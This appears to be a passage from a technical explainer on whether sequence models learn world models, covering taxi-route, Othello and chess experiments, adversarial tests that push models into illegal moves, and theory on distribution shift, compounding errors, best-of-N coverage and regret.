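| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes with 10% random detours | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
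| Valid routes with 75% random detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Passes through the data | until overfitting | 5 | 1 |
| Parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |

For new pairs of origin and destination, 97 per cent of the shortest-path model's routes were the true shortest path. Its distinction recall was low, but an optimal model's would be too. Only one route between any two points occurs in the training data, so an optimal model would give probability zero to every other legal turn and reject most of the true boundary. The low recall shows that the model hasn't learned which turns are legal, but not that it predicts its data badly.

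The test prefixes are also unusual for this model. Vafa and colleagues made them by walking backwards from the chosen intersection along random streets. They kept only prefixes in which the model gave each token a probability above ε, but many of these may still not be shortest paths, in which case the training data don't determine what should follow them.

The random-walk data are different because they support every valid ride within the length limit. Two prefixes of the same length that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, also belong to the same predictive state, because the rest of the ride depends only on where the taxi is, where it must finish and how many turns it may still take. An optimal model would therefore pass the compression test every time, so the score of 0.50 means the model is not optimal.

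The departure may be small, though, because the test is strict. If each continuation has an independent 2.3 per cent chance of failing, only half of all pairs get through 30 continuations without a failure. With 50 turns per continuation, about one rejected turn in 2,000 is enough to produce that failure rate. The same model had a perfect compression score when Vafa and colleagues looked only one token ahead.

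The score also depends heavily on the threshold. In smaller runs, Vafa and colleagues found these values for the random-walk model:

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the lowest threshold, the model accepts nearly everything, so it hardly ever treats equivalent prefixes differently, but it also can't distinguish different states. Vafa and colleagues correctly conclude that the model fails to recover the map at any threshold, but at 0.0001 it comes much closer than the headline figure of 0.50 suggests.

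### Detours

To test whether these failures matter in use, Vafa and colleagues had each model generate routes and sometimes replaced its chosen turn with another legal one. Every detour left a way to reach the destination within the length limit. A random detour is a legal turn picked at random, while an adversarial detour is the legal turn to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

A single real detour gives the shortest-path model an unsupported prefix, because its training data contains no other route between the same two points. When each step had a 1 per cent chance of an adversarial detour, 66 per cent of the model's routes were valid. A typical sequence in this training set has about 40 tokens, so about two-thirds of routes would contain no detour. Nearly every detour therefore seems to have made the route invalid.

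The random-walk model's training data often included taxis moving away from their destination, and detours at 10 per cent of steps did not hurt its performance. When 75 per cent of its turns were adversarial detours, it still completed 51 per cent of routes correctly.

### What else differed between the taxi models

The random-walk model had 39 times as many training tokens as the shortest-path model and 17 times as many parameters. Vafa and colleagues trained both model sizes on each dataset and reported the one that predicted new sequences better. Their comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the routes.

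The model trained on noisy shortest paths is a partial control for model size and amount of training. It is the same size as the random-walk model and processed more tokens (about 8.4 billion over five passes through its data, compared with 4.7 billion), yet its distinction recall was only 0.24. Neither model size nor the amount of training can therefore explain the whole gap between the two models. However, the shortest-path data set was only about a third as large as the random-walk one, and its routes were all fairly direct.

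The test favours the random-walk model, because walking backwards at random produces prefixes like those in its training data. However, the original random-walk model was trained for only one pass through the data, and a longer run might have raised its compression score. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* used six passes on the Manhattan benchmark and reports that performance generally doesn't converge in one. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), which uses the distinction metrics with the same threshold of 0.01, trained 12-layer models for 30 passes.

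### The map inside the random-walk model

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes. Whenever a route contained an illegal turn, their algorithm added a street that would make the turn possible. Some streets on the finished map ran in directions that contradicted their labels, and some passed over other streets. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's errors weren't just occasional slips in an otherwise correct map.

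Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They studied the same model's internal activity and found a representation of nearly every intersection. At one layer, they could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

They then changed the model's activity to test whether its predictions changed accordingly, which a probe alone can't establish. One edit moved the taxi's represented position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test, the model's next turn then led to the destination in at least one case. In another test, they inserted the representation of an intersection and gave the model a turn. For 76.6 per cent of streets, the representation of the correct next intersection grew most.

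Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to interference. The model has to represent thousands of intersections in a small part of its activity, so their representations overlap. If the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for another intersection may be stronger, and the model may predict a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the true position. Many of these mix-ups don't lead to an illegal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar representations. The model can also recover its position from its record of earlier positions.

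The training signal was especially weak at positions where a taxi had made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from its destination. These made up 0.1 per cent of positions in ordinary rides but 5.4 per cent in rides like those used to draw the map. If the model gave illegal turns a total probability of 10 per cent at every such position, its average loss on ordinary rides would rise by only about 0.0001 nats per token.

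The compression score can be low even when the model represents the correct intersection after both prefixes. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of prefixes, of which 94 failed the test. In every pair, the model's activity after both prefixes represented the correct intersection, and the failures arose later, during long continuations. When they kept the prefixes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although both prefixes still led to the correct represented position in 99.8 per cent of cases.

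A low compression score is therefore weak evidence that a network has a wrong map. It is still good evidence that the network predicts badly after some valid prefixes, and users get those predictions. Beckmann and colleagues removed much of the probability of illegal turns by strengthening the signal for the true position, which suggests that the errors come from how the network uses its map. They analyzed the random-walk model in detail, but this doesn't show that the shortest-path models, which have much lower distinction scores, also contain a faithful map.

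### Tournament and random games of Othello

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast between Li and colleagues' two main Othello networks. The championship network, trained on championship games, had a compression score of 0.00 and a distinction recall of 0.27. The synthetic network, trained on random legal games, scored 0.98 and 1.00. When random legal moves replaced 10 per cent of the networks' moves, 5 per cent of the championship network's games remained valid, compared with 97 per cent of the synthetic network's.

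The amount of data differed enormously here. The championship collection has about 140,000 games, while the synthetic network trained on 20 million. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven types of language model on different numbers of games from both collections. These are the percentages of illegal moves for the versions that they trained from scratch, with the lowest and highest of the seven results:

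| Training games | Championship | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20.9 to 49.8 | 35.6 to 73.6 |
| 20,000 | 4.8 to 17.7 | 23.7 to 37.8 |
| Full championship set | 3.6 to 5.7 | |
| 200,000 | | 13.6 to 21.2 |
| 2 million | | 7.7 to 16.3 |
| Full synthetic set | | below 0.1 |

With equal numbers of games, models trained on championship games made fewer illegal moves than models trained on synthetic games. The synthetic-game models did better only when they had millions of games to train on. This doesn't show that models learn the rules better from championship games, because each model was tested on games from the same collection it was trained on. Expert players choose among fewer moves, so a model can often predict a legal move just by predicting a popular one.

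Yuan and Søgaard also had the models generate two moves in a row. For models trained on the full datasets, including those pretrained on ordinary text, the error rate was 21.9 to 37.2 per cent for championship games and 2.8 to 6.2 per cent for synthetic ones. For GPT-2 trained from scratch on championship games, it rose from 5.6 per cent for one move to 28.1 per cent for two. If each move had an independent 5.6 per cent chance of error, the two-move rate would be only about 11 per cent. One possible reason for the larger increase is that the model's own first move leads to a prefix unlike any in championship play. This can't be the full explanation, since errors also increased for synthetic games, where every legal move is supported.

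### Seating puzzles in 2024

Vafa and colleagues' remaining experiment used puzzles about three people in three seats to test language models that had not been trained specifically on the task. Each statement in a puzzle rules out some of the six possible arrangements, and the world state is the set that remains. For example, "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "C is in seat 3, A is in seat 1" lead to the same state, because both leave only the arrangement with A in seat 1, B in seat 2 and C in seat 3.

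Vafa and colleagues couldn't get token probabilities from all of these models, so they asked whether a further statement was possible and let the model reason before it answered. For compression, they tested up to five further statements after two equivalent sets of statements, and a single disagreement counted as a failure. These were some of the results in 2024:

| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
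|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the statements fixed the whole arrangement but passed the compression test for only 21 per cent of states. The test's strictness explains the low score less easily than it does for taxis, because if disagreements were independent, GPT-4 would have to answer differently on about 27 per cent of the further statements to score that low. The paper's text puts every model's compression precision at 40 per cent or less, which doesn't match the table's figure for the larger Qwen model.

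These models are now several generations old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on models from 2025 or 2026, so the 2024 scores are little guide to current models. *RiddleBench* (2025) found that newer models still had trouble with seating puzzles. They often placed the first few people correctly and then broke an early condition when placing someone else. The best model in that study, GPT-oss-120B, solved 69 per cent of all the puzzles in the benchmark. But the benchmark measures whether the final answer is right, so it doesn't show whether a model treats equivalent descriptions alike.

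### Chess against an adversary

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by testing a weaker property. They call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every valid sequence of moves that doesn't end the game, so one illegal move disproves soundness. A sound model may still merge states because it needs only one legal move each time, as with the program that always predicts w for the door.

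They trained 24 transformers on chess games written as lists of moves, four on each of six collections. Three collections contained random legal games, numbering 500,000, 2 million and 10 million. The other three contained stronger play: 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess engine Stockfish against other engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. In each group of four, one model used ordinary next-token prediction. The other three learned the full set of legal moves, the position on the board, or both, in addition to next-token prediction or instead of it.

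The model plays Black and always chooses its most probable move. Its opponent plays White, makes only legal moves and tries to get the model to make an illegal one. The game starts from one of 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the model's own training data. Balogh and Jelasity tried five ways of choosing White's moves:

- *Illegal-move search* looks at the model's possible replies to each legal move and picks the move after which some illegal reply has the highest probability.
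- *Board confusion* picks the move after which a probe's reading of the board has the largest error.
- *Adversarial detours* follow Vafa and colleagues and pick the legal move that the model considers least likely.
- *Random play* picks any legal move.
- *Cooperative play* picks the legal move that the model considers most likely.

None of the 24 models was sound. Illegal-move search was always the most effective strategy, usually by a wide margin. Adversarial detours were about as effective as random moves, perhaps because the models treat most unlikely moves in much the same way. A model that handles detours well may therefore still fail against an opponent that searches for its weaknesses.

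The two largest collections that differ most in style gave these results with next-token training:

| | 10 million random games | 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 2.0 billion | 2.3 billion |
| Average loss on new games, nats per token | 1.75 | 0.77 |
| Legal moves in new games | 99.86% | 99.85% |
| Failures against random play | 67% | 11% |
| Failures against illegal-move search | 97% | about 39% |
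| The same after 20 random opening moves | | 67% |
| The same after 60 random opening moves | | 86% |

On ordinary games, the two models look equally good. Under attack, the one trained on human games looks much better, but not when games start from a strange position. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that this model hadn't learned the general rules and seemed sound only because it stayed close to familiar games.

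A model also fails if it predicts the end of a game that isn't over. Such predictions account for about half of the successes of illegal-move search against the model trained on 10 million random games. None of its training games ended early, so these predictions are clearly errors. But in the Lichess collection, 70 per cent of games ended before the rules required it, mostly by resignation, timeout or an agreed draw. Balogh and Jelasity still count it as a failure when a model predicts the end of the game where a human would resign, although this may be the best prediction for its data.

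The results don't depend on the models always choosing the most probable move. When the models chose at random among their four most probable tokens, illegal-move search succeeded in 96 per cent of games against the random-game model and 65 per cent against the human-game model. Another 24 models, which used the Llama architecture, were even less sound.

### Games longer than any in the data

Balogh and Jelasity removed games longer than 150 moves from the training data. Many models, especially those trained on large datasets to predict all legal moves, became extremely unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves.

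The rules for moving a piece are the same after 151 moves, but every prefix of that length is unsupported, so the training loss did not measure the models' predictions there. The filter also distorts the data just below the limit. A training game that has reached 149 moves must end on the next move, so an optimal model would predict only moves that finish the game, although the rules allow others.

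GPT-2 adds to the problem by learning a separate vector for each position in a sequence. Training never adjusted the vectors for positions beyond the longest training game, just as it never adjusted the embeddings of missing tokens. Some of the Llama models, which represent position differently, could still predict legal moves after 150 moves, most clearly when trained on the full set of legal moves.

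This makes the raw failure rates hard to compare. When the opponent played at random, the model that learned all legal moves from 10 million random games failed in 87 per cent of games, compared with 67 per cent for the next-token model. But its games lasted an average of 131 moves after the opening, while the next-token model's lasted 107. It seems to have followed the rules for longer and then reached the length limit.

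### What the board probes showed

After next-token training, the probes read more than 90 per cent of squares correctly for five of the six collections. When Balogh and Jelasity trained the network and the probe together, accuracy rose to almost 100 per cent for the larger collections. This joint training hardly changed how often illegal-move search succeeded. For the 10 million random games, the search succeeded in 97.6 per cent of games with joint training and 97.2 per cent without it.

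The models made some illegal moves when the opponent was trying to make the probe misread the board. For the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, only 14 per cent of these moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read. With joint training, the figure was 5 per cent. In most cases, then, the network's activity contained enough information to rule out the move, but the network still made it.

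As further evidence that the predictions don't use the board, Balogh and Jelasity compared how changes in the final layer would affect the probe and the next-token prediction. The directions that mattered most for each were almost perpendicular. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in the layer's 768-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular too. A network could also use the board in earlier layers to compute its move, leaving a copy in the final layer that no longer has any effect.

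Beckmann and colleagues made their edits in earlier layers of the taxi model, and these changed its predictions. The two studies are compatible because they concern different networks, layers and worlds. Together they show that an accurate probe needs a further test of whether the model uses what the probe reads. The board in the chess models was readable but apparently of little use at the final layer, while the represented position in the taxi model controlled which turns it predicted.

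### Do random data teach the rules better?

The taxi and Othello results suggest that random sequences teach the rules better than purposeful ones, but the chess results don't fit this pattern. The model trained on human games failed in 86 per cent of games after 60 random opening moves, while the model trained on random games, whose openings were also random, failed in 97 per cent. The openings had different lengths, so the comparison isn't exact, but the human games clearly weren't worse training data in every respect.

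Random and human games differ in how many kinds of position they contain. Random play gives every legal game some probability, whereas people avoid most legal moves. This favours random games for learning what is legal in strange positions. But a finite sample of random games may not contain every kind of position, and it may contain few of the orderly positions common in human games, because random players seldom produce them.

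The collections also differ in how densely they cover the positions they contain. Since a move usually takes two tokens, the average losses imply about 33 equally likely choices per move in random games and about five in human games. As a rough guide, ten moves with five choices each give about 10 million openings, so 16 million human games could contain a typical opening more than once. With 33 choices per move, there would be more than 10^15 openings, and nearly all would be missing from 10 million games, so the random-game model has to generalise almost from the start of each game.

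Finally, the two kinds of data lead to predictions that differ in how peaked they are, and a test of the model's first choice can miss much larger errors when the predictions are more peaked. In a position with 33 equally likely legal moves, each has a probability of about 3 per cent. If the model gives an illegal move 4 per cent, that move becomes its first choice and the model fails the test. A model of human games might give one good move 40 per cent, and an illegal move would then need more than 40 per cent to become the first choice.

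The distinction metric has the opposite bias. It requires a model to accept every legal continuation on the true boundary, so it penalises a model that gives bad but legal moves less than 1 per cent probability. The human-game model concentrates its probability on a few sensible moves, so it could do well in the chess test and badly on distinction recall.

Strong play can also shorten the test. Against random moves, the human-game model's games lasted 50 moves on average after the opening, compared with 107 for the random-game model, so it had fewer chances to make a mistake. Its games were probably shorter because it soon checkmated its opponent. Dividing each model's failure rate by its average game length reduces the human-game model's advantage from about sixfold to about threefold.

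A cleaner experiment would train models of the same size on equal numbers of tokens, with different proportions of random and human games, and test them from the same positions for the same number of moves. It would also have to measure the total probability each model gives to illegal moves, because a model's first choice depends strongly on how peaked its predictions are.

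## When a model in use meets prefixes its training data lacked

The taxi and chess models failed mostly after someone had steered them onto unusual prefixes. How much these failures matter depends on how common such prefixes are in use compared with the training data, and on whether the model, a user or an opponent chooses them.

### What a change in frequency can cost

By the chain rule, the excess loss in training is a weighted sum of the divergences D(x). In use, the same prefixes have different weights. Suppose no prefix makes up more than C times as large a share of predictions in use as in training. No D(x) is negative, so each term in the sum grows by a factor of at most C, and therefore

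expected excess loss in use ≤ C × expected excess loss in training.

Suppose a hospital uses a model only for notes on one group of diseases. Such notes make up a thousandth of the training tokens, and they resemble the hospital's own, so C is 1,000. If the model's excess loss in training is 10^(−4) nats per token, its excess loss at the hospital is at most 0.1 nats per token, and it is that high only if all of the excess loss in training came from these notes. A model with an excess loss of 0.1 nats per token typically gives the actual tokens about 10 per cent less probability than an optimal model would.

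The bound assumes that the correct prediction after a prefix is the same in use as in training. If the hospital has changed its standard treatment since training, the model may confidently predict the old one, and its loss can exceed the bound.

If even one prefix in use is unsupported, C is a positive number divided by zero, so the bound is infinite and uninformative, however low the training loss. Log loss has no upper limit, so a few very bad predictions can dominate the average. The error rate is easier to limit. If 1 per cent of predictions in use follow unsupported prefixes, they add at most one percentage point to it.

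### Text the model writes itself

When a model generates text, each token it picks becomes part of the next prefix. A softmax network gives every string nonzero probability, so it can generate a prefix outside the support of the data even if no user supplies one. The training loss limits how often this happens.

Let ε be the excess loss per sequence, which is the divergence over whole sequences, and let Z be the total probability that the model gives to sequences that can occur. Recall that removing all other sequences and rescaling lowers the excess loss by ln(1/Z). Excess loss can't be negative, so ln(1/Z) is at most ε, and Z is at least e^(−ε). The share of generated sequences that leave the support is 1 − Z, which gives

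share of samples leaving the support ≤ 1 − e^(−ε).

With an excess loss of 10^(−3) nats per token, a sequence of 1,000 tokens has ε = 1, and the limit is 63 per cent. With 10,000 tokens, ε is 10 and the limit is above 99.99 per cent, which is practically no limit.

A model reaches the limit if its only error is giving some probability to impossible tokens. In the 63 per cent case, giving them a total of 0.1 per cent at every step is enough. Once the model generates one, every later prefix in the sequence is unsupported too. At that rate, about 37 per cent of all the model's predictions follow an unsupported prefix.

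Leaving the support isn't always harmful. For example, UUU in a lift log is a possible journey, and a model that writes it may correctly continue with D. Leaving the support can be harmful when a model writes an impossible step in a calculation, because it may base everything that follows on that step.

### Compounding errors

Researchers in imitation learning have studied this problem since before language models became common. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the learner's actions influence the situations it meets later. A learner that drifts off the road in a racing game may end up where the expert never drove. Ross and Bagnell showed that errors compound and derived a bound on the lost reward that grows with the square of the number of steps.

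To see where the square comes from, suppose a task has H steps, each worth one point. At each step before its first mistake, the learner has probability e of making one, and after that mistake it earns nothing more. The learner has H chances to make its first mistake and loses about H/2 points on average when it does, so the expected loss is about eH²/2 when eH is small. With e = 10^(−5), the expected loss is about 5 points in a task of 1,000 steps and about 20 in a task of 2,000.

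*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that training with log loss can avoid this quadratic growth. The analysis compares whole runs. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. An expert and a learner that start together meet the same situations until they first disagree, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same in the expert's runs as in the learner's. The expert's recorded runs are therefore enough to estimate it. A disagreement can lose at most the whole reward, R, so the expected loss of reward is at most R times this probability.

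If the learner chooses among K possible policies, or rules for acting, and trains on n of the expert's runs, its expected loss is at most

8R ln(2K/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 policies, 10,000 runs and δ = 0.05, this is less than 0.9 per cent of R, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000. If the learner can earn a point at every step, R equals H and the bound grows in proportion to H.

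An early mistake can do the same amount of harm in both analyses. Ross and Bagnell's bound starts from an error rate per step, and a given rate does more damage in a longer task. In the analysis by Foster and colleagues, log loss limits the error over a whole run, so longer runs must have a lower error rate per step.

This result holds only if the expert's policy is among the K candidates and ln K doesn't grow with the number of steps. The second condition is plausible for networks that use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. If the expert's choices are partly random and every step earns a reward, the number of runs needed can again grow with the square of H. The theorem also doesn't show that a learner can recover from a mistake, because it treats a mistake as losing the entire reward.

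### A failure on the training distribution itself

Generated text can also fail for reasons other than unfamiliar prefixes. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) distinguish errors that accumulate during generation from a problem with teacher forcing, the usual training method, in which the model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens instead of its own. They argue that this can let a model fit the training data through a shortcut that relies on those true tokens. In a simple planning task, both a transformer and Mamba, a different type of network, failed completely on the distribution they had trained on, although the task is easy to learn.

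Suppose a model must write a route through a maze in which five corridors lead from the entrance and only one reaches the exit. Once the model has seen the true first step, it can predict the others by following the corridor, so only the first step requires planning. A model that never learns to plan gives each corridor a probability of one fifth and takes a wrong one four times out of five. Guessing adds ln 5, or 1.6 nats, to its loss at the first step. If the route has 100 tokens, its average loss rises by only 0.016 nats per token.

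Every training sequence contains the prefix before this choice, so broader coverage wouldn't help. The model isn't optimal on the training data, and its low average loss makes this hard to notice.

### Prefixes that other people choose

The limit of 1 − e^(−ε) doesn't apply to tokens the model didn't choose. For example, a user can paste in a document from a field missing from the training data, or a software tool can return an error message that nobody had seen when the developer collected the data. The model may have given these tokens a tiny probability, but they are still part of the prefix.

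If users' prompts resemble the training text, C may be moderate. But an opponent can search for the prefixes with the largest D(x), as the most successful attack on the chess models did. An opponent who can bring about a situation at will can exploit the model's error there every time, however rare the situation was in training.

Long exchanges with tools combine both problems. The prefix contains the user's request, the model's earlier output and the tool's replies. Even if the training data contains text like each part, it may contain nothing like the combination.

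### When the model can make several attempts

Even if each prompt is exactly as common in use as in training, the model with the lowest loss may not be the most useful. A common way to use a model is best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If a program can check the answers, one correct response among the N is enough.

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that success then depends on how often the model gives good responses far too little probability. They measure this with the coverage profile, Cov_N, which is the probability that a response drawn from the data is at least N times as probable under the data distribution as under the model, so lower values are better. Cov_N describes the model, whereas "coverage" elsewhere in this discussion means what the training data contain.

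Suppose a correct response has probability 0.1 in the data but only 0.001 under the model, a ratio of 100. Ten attempts will find it about 1 per cent of the time, while 1,000 attempts will find it 63 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues prove two general results of this kind, which compare best-of-N sampling with any chosen way of responding, such as drawing from the data:

- If Cov_M is at most one half, then 2M ln(1/a) attempts bring the expected score to within Cov_M + a of the comparison. With M = 100, a = 0.01 and Cov_100 = 0.02, 922 attempts bring it to within 0.03.
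- For any model there is some way of scoring under which N attempts fall short by at least half of Cov_2N. It gives a point only to responses that the model underrates by a factor of 2N or more, and N attempts find these at most half as often as the comparison produces them.

Excess loss is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, while the coverage profile measures how often the ratio is large. A low excess loss guarantees a good profile, because Cov_N is at most ε/(ln N − 1). With ε = 1 nat per sequence and N = 1,000, this bound is 17 per cent. But ε tends to grow with the length of the response. If ε is 20 nats, the bound exceeds 1 for any N below a billion and is therefore uninformative, even though the profile may be excellent.

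Excess loss and Cov_N can differ greatly when an event is rare. If one lift log in a million records a fire and the model gives fires probability zero, its excess loss is infinite, but Cov_N is only one in a million because the model handles every other log well.

Chen and colleagues also trained a transformer in which further training lowered the loss but made the coverage profile worse. The task was to write a path through a graph. Each graph had four valid paths, and the training data contained one of them. A parity rule determined that path for 90 per cent of graphs, and the opposite rule determined it for the other 10 per cent. Working out from the prompt which rule applied required a calculation that was too hard for the model to learn.

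A simplified calculation shows what happens. Suppose the model has learned both rules but can't tell which applies, so it divides its probability between two paths:

| Probability of the common rule's path / the rare rule's path | Expected loss, nats | Success in 8 attempts, common graphs | Success in 8 attempts, rare graphs | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.69 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
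| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.33 | nearly 100% | 57% | 95.7% |

The second model has less than half the loss but fails on many of the rare graphs. In the experiment, coverage was best partway through training, when the network had learned both classes about equally well. Coverage then declined as the network got better on the common class and worse on the rare one.

Chen and colleagues' main theorem shows that next-token prediction can produce a good coverage profile even when the excess loss over whole sequences is very large, provided that one of the candidate models matches the data distribution. But for choosing among versions of a model, they suggest a tournament instead of picking the version with the lowest loss. The tournament counts how often a rival gives a response from the data at least N times as much probability as a given version does, and picks the version whose highest count against any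 rival is lowest.

All of this assumes that the training data contain good responses to the task with reasonable probability. Chen and colleagues also assume that prompts have the same distribution before and after further training. They note that dropping this assumption requires an extra factor for the mismatch, which would play a role similar to C.

### Decisions against an opponent

An opponent who wants the model to fail doesn't have to behave like any source of training data. Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, study a decision maker who uses a model to predict an opponent's next move in each of T rounds. They measure regret, which is how much more the decision maker would have earned per round by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight.

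Suppose the opponent picks 0 or 1 in each round and the decision maker gets a point for guessing it. If the moves come from the data distribution and the model is perfect, guessing the more probable bit does at least as well on average as any guess fixed in advance. But an opponent who knows the model can always pick the bit that the decision maker won't guess. Every guess is then wrong, and since always guessing the more common bit would have been right at least half the time, the regret is at least 0.5. The opponent can do this whatever the model is, so Mohri and colleagues have the decision maker choose partly at random, strongly favouring the action that looks better under the model's prediction.

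Some models remain easy to exploit. Suppose the bits in the data are independent and each is 1 with probability one third. An optimal model always gives 1 a probability of one third, so the decision maker nearly always guesses 0. An opponent who always plays 1 makes the regret almost 1. Missing data can't explain this failure, because every string has positive probability under this distribution. Even after 1,000 ones in a row, one third is still the right prediction for data from this distribution, but the opponent's moves don't come from it.

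A model that gives each bit a probability close to its frequency so far will soon give 1 a high probability. Mohri and colleagues call this the Polya urn model and prove that its regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does. They also show how to modify any model to give it a similar guarantee. The modified model uses the original predictions until their regret is clearly higher than the urn model's would have been, then switches permanently to the urn model's predictions.

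The modification barely changes the distribution over sequences, because the original predictions seldom do badly enough on ordinary data to trigger the switch. With two actions, 10,000 rounds and the parameter α set to 1, the probabilities of any event under the original and modified models differ by at most 0.0002. Yet against the opponent who always plays 1, the modified model switches after about 150 rounds, which reduces the regret from almost 1 to about 0.015.

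A model needs memory to make the switch. Mohri and colleagues prove that if a model sees only the last L tokens, and the game lasts 2L rounds, some models can't be made safe in this way. Any replacement with the same window either gives some event a probability that differs from the original's by more than 1/24 or has regret above 1/24 against some opponent. Their proof uses two sources that produce every window of L bits equally often but always follow it with opposite bits. A model with that window can't distinguish histories in which its predictions succeeded from histories in which they failed. A longer window makes this possible, and the guaranteed bound on regret shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of extra tokens.

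### Training on the model's own outputs

After initial training on text, developers often train a model further on its own responses. The model's own probabilities then determine how much weight each prefix has. If UUU never appears in the original data but the model writes it in one lift log out of 1,000, a million of its logs provide about 1,000 opportunities to correct what it predicts after UUU.

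Someone has to supply the corrections, however. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced DAgger, a method in which the learner acts and an expert indicates what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The expert therefore determines the right prediction after an unsupported prefix, because the data distribution doesn't. Foster and colleagues explain that the guarantee depends on how much a single wrong action can reduce the reward if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If this reduction stays small however long the task is, the total lost reward grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

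Foster and colleagues also prove that, under the conditions of their theorem, querying the expert in this way can't improve the general guarantee that log loss already gives. They still expect it to help in practice, for reasons that current theory doesn't capture well. One possible reason, they say, is that no candidate policy matches the expert exactly.

Reinforcement learning replaces the expert with a score and trains the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The model can learn only from responses it generates. If a correct response has probability 10^(−6), there is a 99.9 per cent chance that 1,000 attempts will all miss it, leaving no success to reinforce. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning can fail when the model lacks coverage, though they say the minimal conditions for success are unclear.

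The original training on text can make this search easier. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves that a model with a small prediction error must put most of its probability on plausible tokens. Further training then has to choose among k plausible tokens instead of all d tokens in the vocabulary, and a term in the bound on lost reward falls from about ln d to about ln k. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20 plausible ones, that term falls from about 11.5 to 3.0. But concentrating probability this way also makes it harder to find a good response that begins with a token the original data made implausible.

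Prefixes that appear in neither the training prompts nor the model's responses still have zero weight. A chess model that trains by playing against itself may never see the strange openings an opponent would choose. A prefix's weight also changes as the model improves. Once the model stops writing UUU, it gets no more training on what follows it, and later updates could make that prediction worse without raising the loss.

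Developers can add the missing prefixes to the training data. To train a small transformer that was harder to exploit, Mohri and colleagues added urn-model sequences on which the original network had accumulated high regret. They ignored the loss on each sequence until regret had become high, so the new network learned from these sequences what to do once its usual predictions had failed. Its regret approached zero on all eight test distributions. Averaged over the original data, its next-token probabilities differed from the original network's by 0.020, compared with 0.016 between two networks trained on the original data with different random seeds.
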